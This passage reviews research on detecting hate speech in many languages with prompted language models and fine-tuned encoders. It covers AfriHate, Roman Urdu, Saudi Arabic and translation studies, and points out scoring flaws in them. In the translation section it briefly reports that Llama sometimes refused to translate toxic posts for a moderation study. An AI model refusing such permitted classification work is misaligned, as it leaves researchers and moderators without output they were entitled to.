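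### Encoders that stopped flagging anything

Fine-tuned encoders did much worse than prompts on HateCheck, which Ghorbanpour and colleagues take as a sign that large language models generalise better. The table compares the two encoders with the best prompt in each language:

| Language | Hateful share of the dataset | Encoders on HateCheck | Best prompt on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 42.4% | 70.6 and 74.4 | 89.7 |
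| Italian | 41.8% | 52.1 and 54.1 | 84.2 |
| Spanish | 41.5% | 60.9 and 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 31.5% | 57.3 and 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 23.9 and 25.5 | 71.9 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 23.3 and 24.9 | 66.0 |
| French | 11.0% | 25.9 and 26.6 | 84.6 |

The encoders in the last three languages scored between 0.23 and 0.27, and they seem to have flagged almost nothing as hateful. About 31% of the sentences in the original HateCheck are harmless. If the other versions have a similar mix, a program that always answers "not hateful" has a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 1 on the harmless class, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.31 × 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1), or 0.47. Its F1 on the hateful class is zero, so its macro F1 is about 0.24.

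The cause is probably the training data. After setting aside the test and validation posts, the researchers had roughly 220 hateful posts to train on in French, 260 in Hindi and 420 in Arabic. Harmless posts outnumbered these so heavily that an encoder could do well by rarely flagging anything. The Arabic encoders scored about 70 on real Arabic posts but did not detect hate in HateCheck's sentences. Giving the hateful posts more weight in training, or lowering the threshold for a flag, might have helped.

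The other four languages are better evidence of how much better prompts generalise than encoders do than the 58-point gap in French, because their encoders had not collapsed. The best prompts still beat those encoders by 15 to 30 points. That advantage is probably real, although the encoders were trained on narrower data. For example, a model trained on Spanish posts about immigrants and women has had little chance to learn about attacks on disabled people, which HateCheck also covers.

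In the Danish comparison by Adl Zarabi and colleagues, an encoder called ScandiBERT failed in the opposite way, scoring 0.66 on the balanced test by labelling every post offensive. On the smaller test set, the best encoder that distinguished between posts scored 0.61 and the best prompted model scored 0.68, a gap well within the margin of error. The researchers also retrained collapsed encoders up to five times and kept the version with the best test score, which inflates the encoders' scores. They used a light form of fine-tuning and leave open whether stronger training would close the gap.

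### English instructions or local ones?

A prompt can give its instructions in English even when the post is in another language. With early models, this was often hard to avoid. *Evaluation of large language models using an Indian language LGBTI+ lexicon* (2023) first tried prompts in Indian languages, but two of its models produced no output, so it switched to prompts that mixed English with Indian-language words.

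In *Better to Ask in English*, Dey, Tarannum and colleagues (2024) tested the wording more systematically on two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and sorting texts by topic. They compared instructions written by native speakers of Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with instructions machine-translated from other languages. The difference hardly mattered for GPT-4, which scored 72 on the first task in Hindi with the native speaker's instructions and 71 with a translation from English.

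The most useful recent test uses memes instead of plain posts. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, gave six models memes from Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish datasets, with instructions either in English or in the meme's language. These are the average scores, multiplied by 100:

| Model | English, no examples | Native, no examples | English, one example per class | Native, one example per class |
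|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.1 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.4 | 54.9 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.2 | 49.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 31.4 | 38.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 48.2 | 28.7 | 43.5 | 52.8 |

The paper's abstract recommends native-language prompts, but English instructions did better for four of the six models when the prompt included no examples. GPT-4o mini's score on Arabic memes fell from 66 with English instructions to 32 with Arabic ones. With one example per class, native-language instructions did better for four models and equally well for GPT-4o mini. Perhaps the examples clarified instructions that the models had misunderstood.

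The strongest model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no difference on average. Its score rose by about 8 points in German and fell by about as much in Italian, but the German set has only 179 memes. English instructions therefore seem a reasonable default, especially for prompts without examples. A team that prefers instructions its local moderators can read should lose little with a strong model, though it ought to check this on text posts.

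### Translating the post first

Translating the post is riskier than changing the instructions, because translation may remove something the model needs. Dey and colleagues compared existing versions of the same texts in four languages and found that models did better on the English ones, at least on the sentence task, where GPT-4 scored 87 in English and between 65 and 72 in the other languages. On topics, it did about equally well in all four. Ghorbanpour and colleagues and a later study of Urdu both cite this work as evidence that translating posts into English improves classification, but Dey and colleagues did not translate the inputs before classifying them.

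*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, tested this directly. Llama-3.1 8B judged whether posts in 17 languages were toxic, either from the original text or after translating it into English itself. Translation helped only slightly overall, but it improved results in six of the seven languages with the fewest resources. Llama did both the translation and the classification, so the improvement didn't come from a better translator. Writing out the English version apparently helped the model use what it had already learned.

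In six of those seven languages, though, a small English encoder given Llama's translations outperformed Llama's own classifications. Llama sometimes refused to translate a toxic post, which left the classifier with no input. A version of Llama fine-tuned for translation produced valid translations of all the refused posts that annotators checked.

Toxicity is also a broader category than hate speech. A rough translation will often preserve an obscenity but may lose an insinuation about a particular group.

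Translating a post into English can change the label a model gives it. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label about 4,500 Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and then label their own English translations of the posts. The label changed for 16% to 18% of posts with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and for 27% and 32% with two small open models.

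Kara-Isitt and colleagues emphasise the posts that a model labelled normal in Urdu but flagged in English translation, and treat these as harm the model had missed. With GPT-4o, 18% of all posts changed label after translation, but only 2.4% changed in this way. In the other cases, GPT-4o switched between "hateful" and "offensive", or flagged only the Urdu version. The researchers did not check which version agreed more often with the annotators, so the results don't show whether translation made the labels better or worse. The number of changes also depended on the translator. On a sample of 125 posts, 12% to 15% of labels changed with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with NLLB, an open translation model.

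The meme study provides clearer evidence against translation. Translating the captions lowered scores for every model. One Arabic caption was an exaggerated complaint from a lovers' quarrel, which Google Translate rendered as "You made me hate girls." In English it looks like hatred of women, and the model flagged it. The test may overstate the loss, because the researchers left any text inside the images untranslated, so a meme could end up in two languages. But *CulturALL* (2026) found a similar loss on text questions that depend on local culture, with accuracy 8 points lower, at 36%, when the prompts were translated into English.

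Translation is therefore most promising when a model reads the language badly but can still translate it decently. When the model reads the language well, translation mainly risks losing slang and irony. Putting both the original and the translation in the prompt might avoid some of that loss, and would be easy to test.

### Telling the model where a post comes from

Mentioning a country or culture in the prompt gives the model context for reading the post without changing the post itself. According to Ghorbanpour and colleagues, *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that geographical cues can bring a model's judgments closer to those of people in the region. Even with such a cue, the model may not know the local slurs and jokes.

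Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested a weaker cue in a prompt that contained a definition, named the language of the post, and asked the model to consider the "cultural context, idioms, and societal norms" of its speakers. Across four models and the two languages with full results, this prompt scored higher than a nearly identical definition prompt without the cue in three of eight comparisons and lower in five. The largest gain, 17 points for Llama in Portuguese, started from one of the suspiciously low scores. The cue may be too vague. For example, it names Spanish without specifying whether the writer is in Mexico or Spain, and it asks the model to consider idioms without explaining any.

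Another study often cited on this question, *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (Hossain, Roy and Das, 2025), asked three small models to guess which of five regions a translated comment came from. It did not test such a cue. Llama 2 named the right region for 39% of the hateful comments it had caught, DeepSeek Coder for 24% and Code Llama for 10%. Random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

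A more basic problem is that the hate speech scores imply that Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder flagged every harmless comment as hateful. Code Llama, for example, caught 353 of 500 hateful comments with a precision of 41%, which means it also flagged about 500 harmless ones, the full set. Either the models did this or the scoring went wrong, so the study is a poor guide to the value of geography.

Explaining the reference in a post looks more promising than naming a place. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) presents a system that adds notes on Korean events, attitudes and internet slang to Korean comments. With the notes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.92, and the accuracy of three non-Korean people rose from 0.22 to 0.61. The size of these gains is almost meaningless, because the researchers tested only 12 comments, hand-picked for their reliance on Korean culture, and the people judged the same comments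 twice. Still, it makes sense that a model would need an explanation of a nickname to classify an insult that uses it.

Even when a prompt correctly names the country a post comes from, people in that country can disagree about whether the post is hateful. In *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025), American and British annotators agreed with each other more than Americans and Singaporeans did, but Singaporeans agreed with one another even less often than they agreed with Americans. If a prompt tells the model to judge a post as a Singaporean would, there may be no shared Singaporean view for it to apply. A platform would do better to state its own rule in the prompt and add the local facts needed to apply it.

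## What works in languages with few resources?

When a model's training text contained little of a language, several things can go wrong, and rewording the prompt fixes only some of them.

The most basic problem is how software splits the text into tokens. It uses a vocabulary of letter sequences that were common in the training text. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in a rarer language may be split into several fragments. Each fragment also occurs in many unrelated words, so it gives less information about the word's meaning. The splitting also means that every example in the prompt uses more tokens.

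Labelled posts don't fully make up for missing pre-training. AfriBERTa, an encoder for African languages, had no Arabic-script text in its pre-training data. *AfriHate* reports that, after fine-tuning on labelled tweets, it scored 30 in Algerian Arabic and 68 in Moroccan Arabic. AfroXLMR, whose pre-training data included the script, scored 61 and 80 with the same labels.

Spelling is another obstacle. Many people in Pakistan and India write Urdu online in Latin letters, with no standard spelling. In the master's thesis *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu*, Zubair (2025) gives the example of the word for "good", which people write as "acha", "achaa" and in other ways. The same spelling can also have different meanings, such as "badal", which can mean "cloud" or "change". Writers often mix languages within a post too, so a model may need to know words from both languages to understand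 a sentence.

A model that can process every word of a post may still miss its local meaning. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. In one Tigrinya tweet, a user asked whether Tigrayans have nobody like Bismarck, who unified Germany. Annotators labelled the tweet as ethnic hate, though it contains no slur and someone unfamiliar with Ethiopian politics might read it as a question about history.

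The additions to a prompt should help with some of these problems more than others. The table gives expectations, not test results:

| Problem | Definition | Labelled examples | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words split into rare fragments | No help | Little help | No help |
| Many spellings of one word | No help | Can show a few of them | Can restate the word, if the model recognises it |
| Unknown slur or nickname | Helps only with a glossary | Help if one contains the word | Likely to produce a guess |
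| Unfamiliar target group | Can name the group | Can show an attack on it | Little help |
| Insinuation | Can state that hints count | Can show a similar hint | Can spell out the hint, if the model knows the background |

Models with safety training also refuse some hateful posts in any language, and a study should report how it counted those refusals.

### Fifteen African languages

*AfriHate* contains tweets in Algerian Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Moroccan Arabic, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, Xhosa, Yorùbá and Zulu. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and in each language another native speaker checked their work. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu.

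The researchers found most of the tweets by searching for keywords, including some from the followers of local influencers. They also included at least 100 tweets from every class in each test set. The test sets therefore contain a far larger share of hateful tweets than an ordinary day's tweets would.

They tried five prompt templates in English, all of which defined the three classes. These are the average macro F1 scores across the templates and languages, multiplied by 100, for six of the models they tested:

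| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.1 | 39.4 | 40.5 | 42.1 |
| Aya-23 35B | 19.2 | 46.3 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.6 | 52.9 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.0 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 68.7 | 70.5 | 71.7 |

Five examples can't have taught Gemma 2 9B any Igbo or Twi, so its jump of 31 points probably came from no longer overusing one label. Mistral seems to have had the same problem in Hausa. With no examples, its accuracy was 10.5% and its macro F1 was 6.8, roughly what a program would get by labeling every tweet "hate", the rarest label in Hausa. After the first few examples, the models' knowledge of the language seems to have set the limit, and more examples added little.

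The researchers also used the same few examples to train a small classifier with SetFit, a method that adjusts a sentence embedding model on a handful of labelled texts. It scored 53.0 with 20 examples, higher than Mistral 7B and Aya-23 but lower than the Gemma and Llama models in the table.

GPT-4o's lead may be smaller than reported, because its F1 and accuracy scores seem to be swapped. With 20 examples, its listed accuracy is lower than its listed macro F1 in all 15 languages, which is very unlikely when one class is much more common than the others. The large open models show the opposite pattern. If the scores are swapped, GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from about 47 with no examples to 66 with 20, a gain similar to that of the open models, and its final lead over Gemma 2 27B was about 7 points instead of 13.

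### How far behind a trained encoder?

The best encoder, AfroXLMR-76L, learned from about 62,000 labelled tweets in all 15 languages together. Its headline average is 78.2, compared with 71.7 for GPT-4o with 20 examples. A separate breakdown by class gives a cleaner comparison because it lists an F1 for each label. The averages in the last row are calculated from that breakdown:

| Language | Encoder, macro F1 | GPT-4o, macro F1 | Encoder, hate only | GPT-4o, hate only |
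|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | 81.6 | 57.7 | 72.0 | 38.5 |
| Hausa | 78.1 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Tigrinya | 74.5 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| Amharic | 75.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 80.5 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 63.7 | 63.5 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Somali | 60.9 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Algerian Arabic | 69.0 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 71.4 |
| Yorùbá | 59.4 | 71.5 | 11.8 | 53.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.3 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 62.1 |

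The encoder leads by 6 points on average, about the same as in the headline figures, but the gap varies widely by language. GPT-4o was 24 points behind in Xhosa and 12 ahead in Yorùbá.

A shortage of hateful training tweets probably explains the Yorùbá result. By the published count, the dataset has only 150 hateful Yorùbá tweets, and at least 100 of them are in the test set, which leaves at most 50 for training the encoder. GPT-4o didn't depend on those tweets because it could already recognize some hate speech.

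Zulu doesn't fit this explanation. Its data had even fewer hateful tweets, yet the encoder scored 79.6 on them and GPT-4o only 67.8. Nearly all the hate in the Zulu data concerns ethnicity, so the encoder may have needed only a few dozen tweets to learn the usual slurs. Training on the other languages also helped, as an encoder trained on Zulu alone scored 68.8.

A team with few hateful posts in its own language therefore has two reasonable options, prompting a strong model or training an encoder on several related datasets at once. To choose between them, it would need a test set in that language, since results from neighbouring languages are a poor guide.

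### More reading instead of a longer prompt

Researchers can also pre-train an encoder on more text in the target language before they fine-tune it on labels. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) continued pre-training AfroXLMR on about 3.6 million unlabelled sentences from Twitter and news sites in 14 African languages, then fine-tuned it on the AfriHate labels.

The new encoder's reported average on AfriHate was 68.8, compared with 63.5 for GPT-4o, 62.1 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24.3 for Gemma 1.1 7B. The last three models were prompted without examples, and each of their scores is the best from five prompts.

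The gap between the encoder and GPT-4o is only 5 points, even though the encoder had thousands of labelled tweets and GPT-4o had none. This is a better guide to what prompting can achieve than the 44-point gap between the encoder and Gemma 1.1 7B, because Gemma 2 9B, a later model of similar size, gained 31 points from five examples in the *AfriHate* tests.

GPT-4o's zero-shot score of 63.5 is also close to the 62.7 in the *AfriHate* table, which counts against the idea that those scores were swapped. But choosing the best of five prompts raises a score, and the two teams may have calculated F1 differently, so GPT-4o's true zero-shot score is still uncertain.

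The extra pre-training raised the encoder's average by 4 or 5 points. It gained 7 points in Oromo and 8 in Xhosa, but almost nothing in Swahili or Somali. Much of the average gain came from Yorùbá, where the score rose from 53 to 78. An encoder that scores about 80 on two classes and zero on the third averages 53, so the original encoder probably never predicted "hate" in Yorùbá. The 25-point rise may therefore reflect the encoder predicting that label again rather than a better grasp of the language. The gain was also fragile, since the score fell back to 55 after one more round of pre-training on other unlabelled tweets.

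No 2026 model seems to have a published AfriHate score. The nearest evidence is the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), which compares models on seven other language tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 did fairly well, but every model tested scored higher in English than its average across the African languages. In Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic, Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well as in English. But a model needs only a few familiar words to recognise a topic, so that result may not carry over to detecting an insinuation about a neighbouring ethnic group.

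### Ten examples in Roman Urdu

Roman Urdu has plenty of labelled posts but counts as low-resource because standard text is scarce. The PURUTT dataset contains 72,771 social media comments, 18% of them labelled toxic, a category that includes offensive language as well as hate speech.

In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Zubair, Asif and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on this dataset. According to the abstract, Mistral 7B scored 0.56 with no examples and 0.67 with a few, and a partly trained prompt reached 0.87. In the detailed results, however, GPT-3.5 rather than Mistral produced the prompting scores, which were 0.67 with no examples and 0.86 with ten. The partly trained prompt scored 0.69. The detailed figures are more credible because their precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other.

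| Method | Model | Labelled comments | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Mistral 7B | None | 0.56 |
| Zero-shot prompt | GPT-3.5 | None | 0.67 |
| Few-shot prompt | GPT-3.5 | 10 in each prompt | 0.86 |
| Partly trained prompt | Multilingual BERT | 128 for training | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning a small part of the model | Mistral 7B | About 43,700 for training | 0.94 |

The 0.56 comes from an earlier paper, *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Zubair, Saeed and colleagues, 2026), and probably isn't a prompting score. The paper describes no written instruction. The program fed each comment to the model and chose the class with the higher probability. The researchers ran multilingual BERT the same way, although BERT can't follow instructions. If they added a new output layer to each model without training it, the answers would be close to random.

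The six models' results look random. Their average recall over the two classes was between 0.49 and 0.56, and guessing gives 0.50. Multilingual BERT had an accuracy of 0.18 and a macro F1 of 0.15, exactly what a program would score by labelling every comment toxic. Mistral's 0.56 is therefore very weak evidence of how well it can classify Roman Urdu.

GPT-3.5's results are more useful. With no examples, it caught about 95% of the toxic comments but wrongly flagged a third of the others. With ten examples, it caught about 88% and wrongly flagged only 8%. These percentages are calculated from its accuracy and average recall. As in several earlier tests, the examples mainly reduced over-flagging, but they also made the model miss more toxic comments.

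### Labels that leaked into the prompt

Part of that gain came from a flaw in the test. The program divided the comments into batches of 100 and drew five toxic and five harmless examples from each batch. It then classified all 100 comments, including the ten whose labels were already in the prompt. An average batch has 18 toxic comments, so the model could see the correct label for more than a quarter of them.

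If the model got all ten of those comments right by copying, its overall results imply that it caught roughly 84% of the toxic comments among the other 90 and wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones, for a macro F1 of about 0.82 on those 90. Copying therefore probably explains only a small part of the rise from 0.67 to 0.86, although similar comments in the same batch could also have helped.

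The program drew new examples for each of 728 batches, so the average score doesn't depend on one lucky draw. Ten random examples do seem to have helped GPT-3.5 in Roman Urdu, whereas the ten that Guo and colleagues used in English lowered its score.

This result doesn't show that ten labels are enough to run such a system. The program used 7,280 labelled comments as examples in total, and it could choose them only because every batch was already labelled. A moderator would have to pick one set of examples in advance, which could score above or below the average. A fair repeat would draw the examples from a separate pool and report the spread of scores as well as the mean.

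### A prompt nobody can read

The partly trained prompt in the Roman Urdu study was made with a method called prompt tuning. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. A written prompt can use only the vectors that belong to real tokens. In prompt tuning, researchers add vectors that belong to no token and use a training program to adjust their numbers.

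With N labelled posts, the program looks for the vectors v that make the correct labels most probable:

v = argmin over v of −Σ log P(yᵢ | v, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a post and yᵢ is its label. The model's own weights stay fixed. The result resembles a prompt because it sits in front of the post, but nobody can read it or type it into a chatbot. Making one takes labelled data and access to the inside of the model, so it is better seen as a cheap form of training than as a way of wording a request.

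Zubair and colleagues combined such vectors with a short written phrase and a blank for multilingual BERT to fill. Words such as "pyaar" (love) and "dua" (prayer) counted as non-toxic, and "nafrat" (hatred) and "lanat" (curse) as toxic. This turns classification into the gap-filling task that BERT learned in pre-training.

With 128 training comments, the combination scored 0.685, and a fixed phrase, "Ye hai" ("This is") followed by the blank, scored 0.681. With 32 comments, the fixed phrase was slightly ahead. The trained vectors therefore added nothing measurable. The fixed phrase's score also improved with more training comments. Since the phrase itself contains nothing to train, the program must have adjusted BERT's own weights in that condition, which means neither method tests wording alone.

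### Training a thousandth of the model

The highest Roman Urdu scores came from LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method for fine-tuning a large model cheaply. A model's weights are arranged in big tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

new W = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the size of the correction. Zubair and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 8. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices together contain only about 131,000. In total, they trained about 7 million numbers, roughly a thousandth of a model with 7 billion.

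Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B both reached a macro F1 of 0.94, and Gemma 2B reached 0.91. Multilingual BERT, trained the same way, reached 0.82, so the larger models had an advantage once they had labels to learn from. The scores for DeepSeek and Falcon are less reliable, because the two models have identical results in one table and different results in another.

The improvement from 0.86 with a prompt to 0.94 with LoRA is worthwhile. GPT-3.5 with a prompt misclassified about 9% of comments, while Mistral with LoRA misclassified under 4%. But LoRA used about 43,700 labelled comments, which almost no low-resource language has. Tests in other languages have found that a few hundred to a few thousand labels can be enough for fine-tuning to outperform prompting, and it would be useful to know how many Roman Urdu needs. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a current one might narrow the gap without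 any training.

### Saudi tweets with one and three examples

Arabic is a major written language, but its regional dialects are much scarcer in training text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Arabic Dialects*, Fallatah (2025) tested three general models and ALLaM, which a Saudi government agency developed for Arabic and English, on Saudi tweets. Fallatah asked the models only whether a tweet was "offensive" or "not", without a definition. The one-example prompt included one tweet for each label, two in total.

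Fallatah used one sample with 800 tweets in each class and another of about 1,600 in which 27% were offensive, as in the original data. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Model | Balanced: none | One | Three | Original mix: none | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
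| ALLaM 7B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

On the balanced sample, three examples raised every model's score by 3 to 6 points. On the original mix, a single example per label lowered all four scores. Three examples clearly helped only Gemma, and GPT-4o scored the same as it had with none. Fallatah's conclusion that all the models benefit from examples therefore holds only for the balanced sample.

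Over-flagging explains the difference for GPT-4o. Its accuracy and recall on the original mix imply that adding one example raised its detection rate from about 81% to 94% and its false alarm rate from about 11% to 20%. This improves results overall when half the tweets are offensive but worsens them when most are harmless.

The two samples also show how much the choice of examples can matter. With three examples, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 17.5% of the harmless tweets in the balanced sample and missed 9.9% of the offensive ones. In the other sample, it wrongly flagged 12.1% and missed 17.1%. Fallatah attributes the difference to the model favouring the majority class. But GPT-4o labels one tweet at a time, without information about how common offensive tweets are in the sample.

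A more likely cause is that the program drew different random examples for the two runs. Gemma's and ALLaM's false alarm rates also fell by about 6 points, as they would if all the models had received the same new examples. When the prompt contained no examples, average recall differed by only 1 or 2 points between the samples.

All four models beat the fine-tuned encoder in the comparison, which scored 0.71 and 0.70. But the encoder had learned from other Arabic data, and Fallatah did not train it on Saudi tweets. The result suggests that prompting works better than reusing an existing encoder, but doesn't show whether it works better than training one on local posts.

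### Which errors could a better prompt fix?

Fallatah also sorted 60 misclassified tweets, 15 from each model, by the main cause of the error. Implicit hate and indirect language accounted for 30%, dialect for 20%, and people or groups that the model couldn't identify for 17%. Sensitive topics and doubtful labels accounted for 10% each. With only 60 tweets, the margin of error on the 30% figure is about 12 percentage points. Many of the tweets could also fit more than one category.

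Even so, the categories are a useful guide to what each addition to a prompt might do. In one tweet, the writer said they were from a certain region, had never heard of some custom, and wondered where people got it from. Fallatah reads this as a claim of regional superiority. Asking the model to reason might help it recognize that claim, but only if it has information about how people in the regions regard each other.

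Examples seem better suited to errors about sensitive topics. One model flagged a tweet that supported banning a video game because people had become addicted to it, perhaps because "addicted" often appears near abuse. A harmless example about addiction might correct this error. Dialect words and local names need a short glossary, like the notes GPT-4o received on Korean slang and events.

Fallatah removed hashtags, mentions and all non-Arabic characters before classification, which probably made some tweets harder to classify than they would be on a platform. A hashtag may be the only clue to who a tweet is about, and removing Latin letters deletes the English part of a mixed-language sentence. The study therefore can't show how well the models handle mixed-language posts.

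Bengali has similar problems. *BIDWESH* (2025) presents a dataset of hate speech in regional Bengali dialects, and notes that earlier datasets had mostly left out local dialects, cultural references and mixed-language text. It also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 98.53% accuracy on Bengali posts with zero-shot prompts and "balanced loss strategies". A loss is a quantity minimised during training, so the method can't have been zero-shot prompting alone. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how well prompting works in Bengali, and especially in its dialects.

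### Definitions and reasoning

The African, Roman Urdu and Saudi studies all measured the effect of examples, but none isolated the effect of a definition or of reasoning. *AfriHate* came closest by using five templates, but its main results are averages over all five.

One of the five templates defines hate speech as hatred based on political affiliation, race, ethnicity and other characteristics. The other four use a dictionary definition that lists race, religion, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and covers politics only under "other characteristics". Annotators marked politics as the target in about 77% of cases in Tigrinya and 89% in Kinyarwanda, so a model that applies the dictionary definition narrowly could miss most of the hate speech in those languages or label it as merely abusive.

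One of the four templates with the dictionary definition asks the model to explain its reasoning before it answers, and the other three ask only for a label. Separate scores for each template would allow two comparisons in 15 languages. The first would show whether naming politics in the definition helps where most hate is political, and the second would show whether reasoning helps when a model is weak in the language. The comparisons would be imperfect because the templates' wording also differs in other ways, but the researchers have already run the prompts and would only need to publish the scores.
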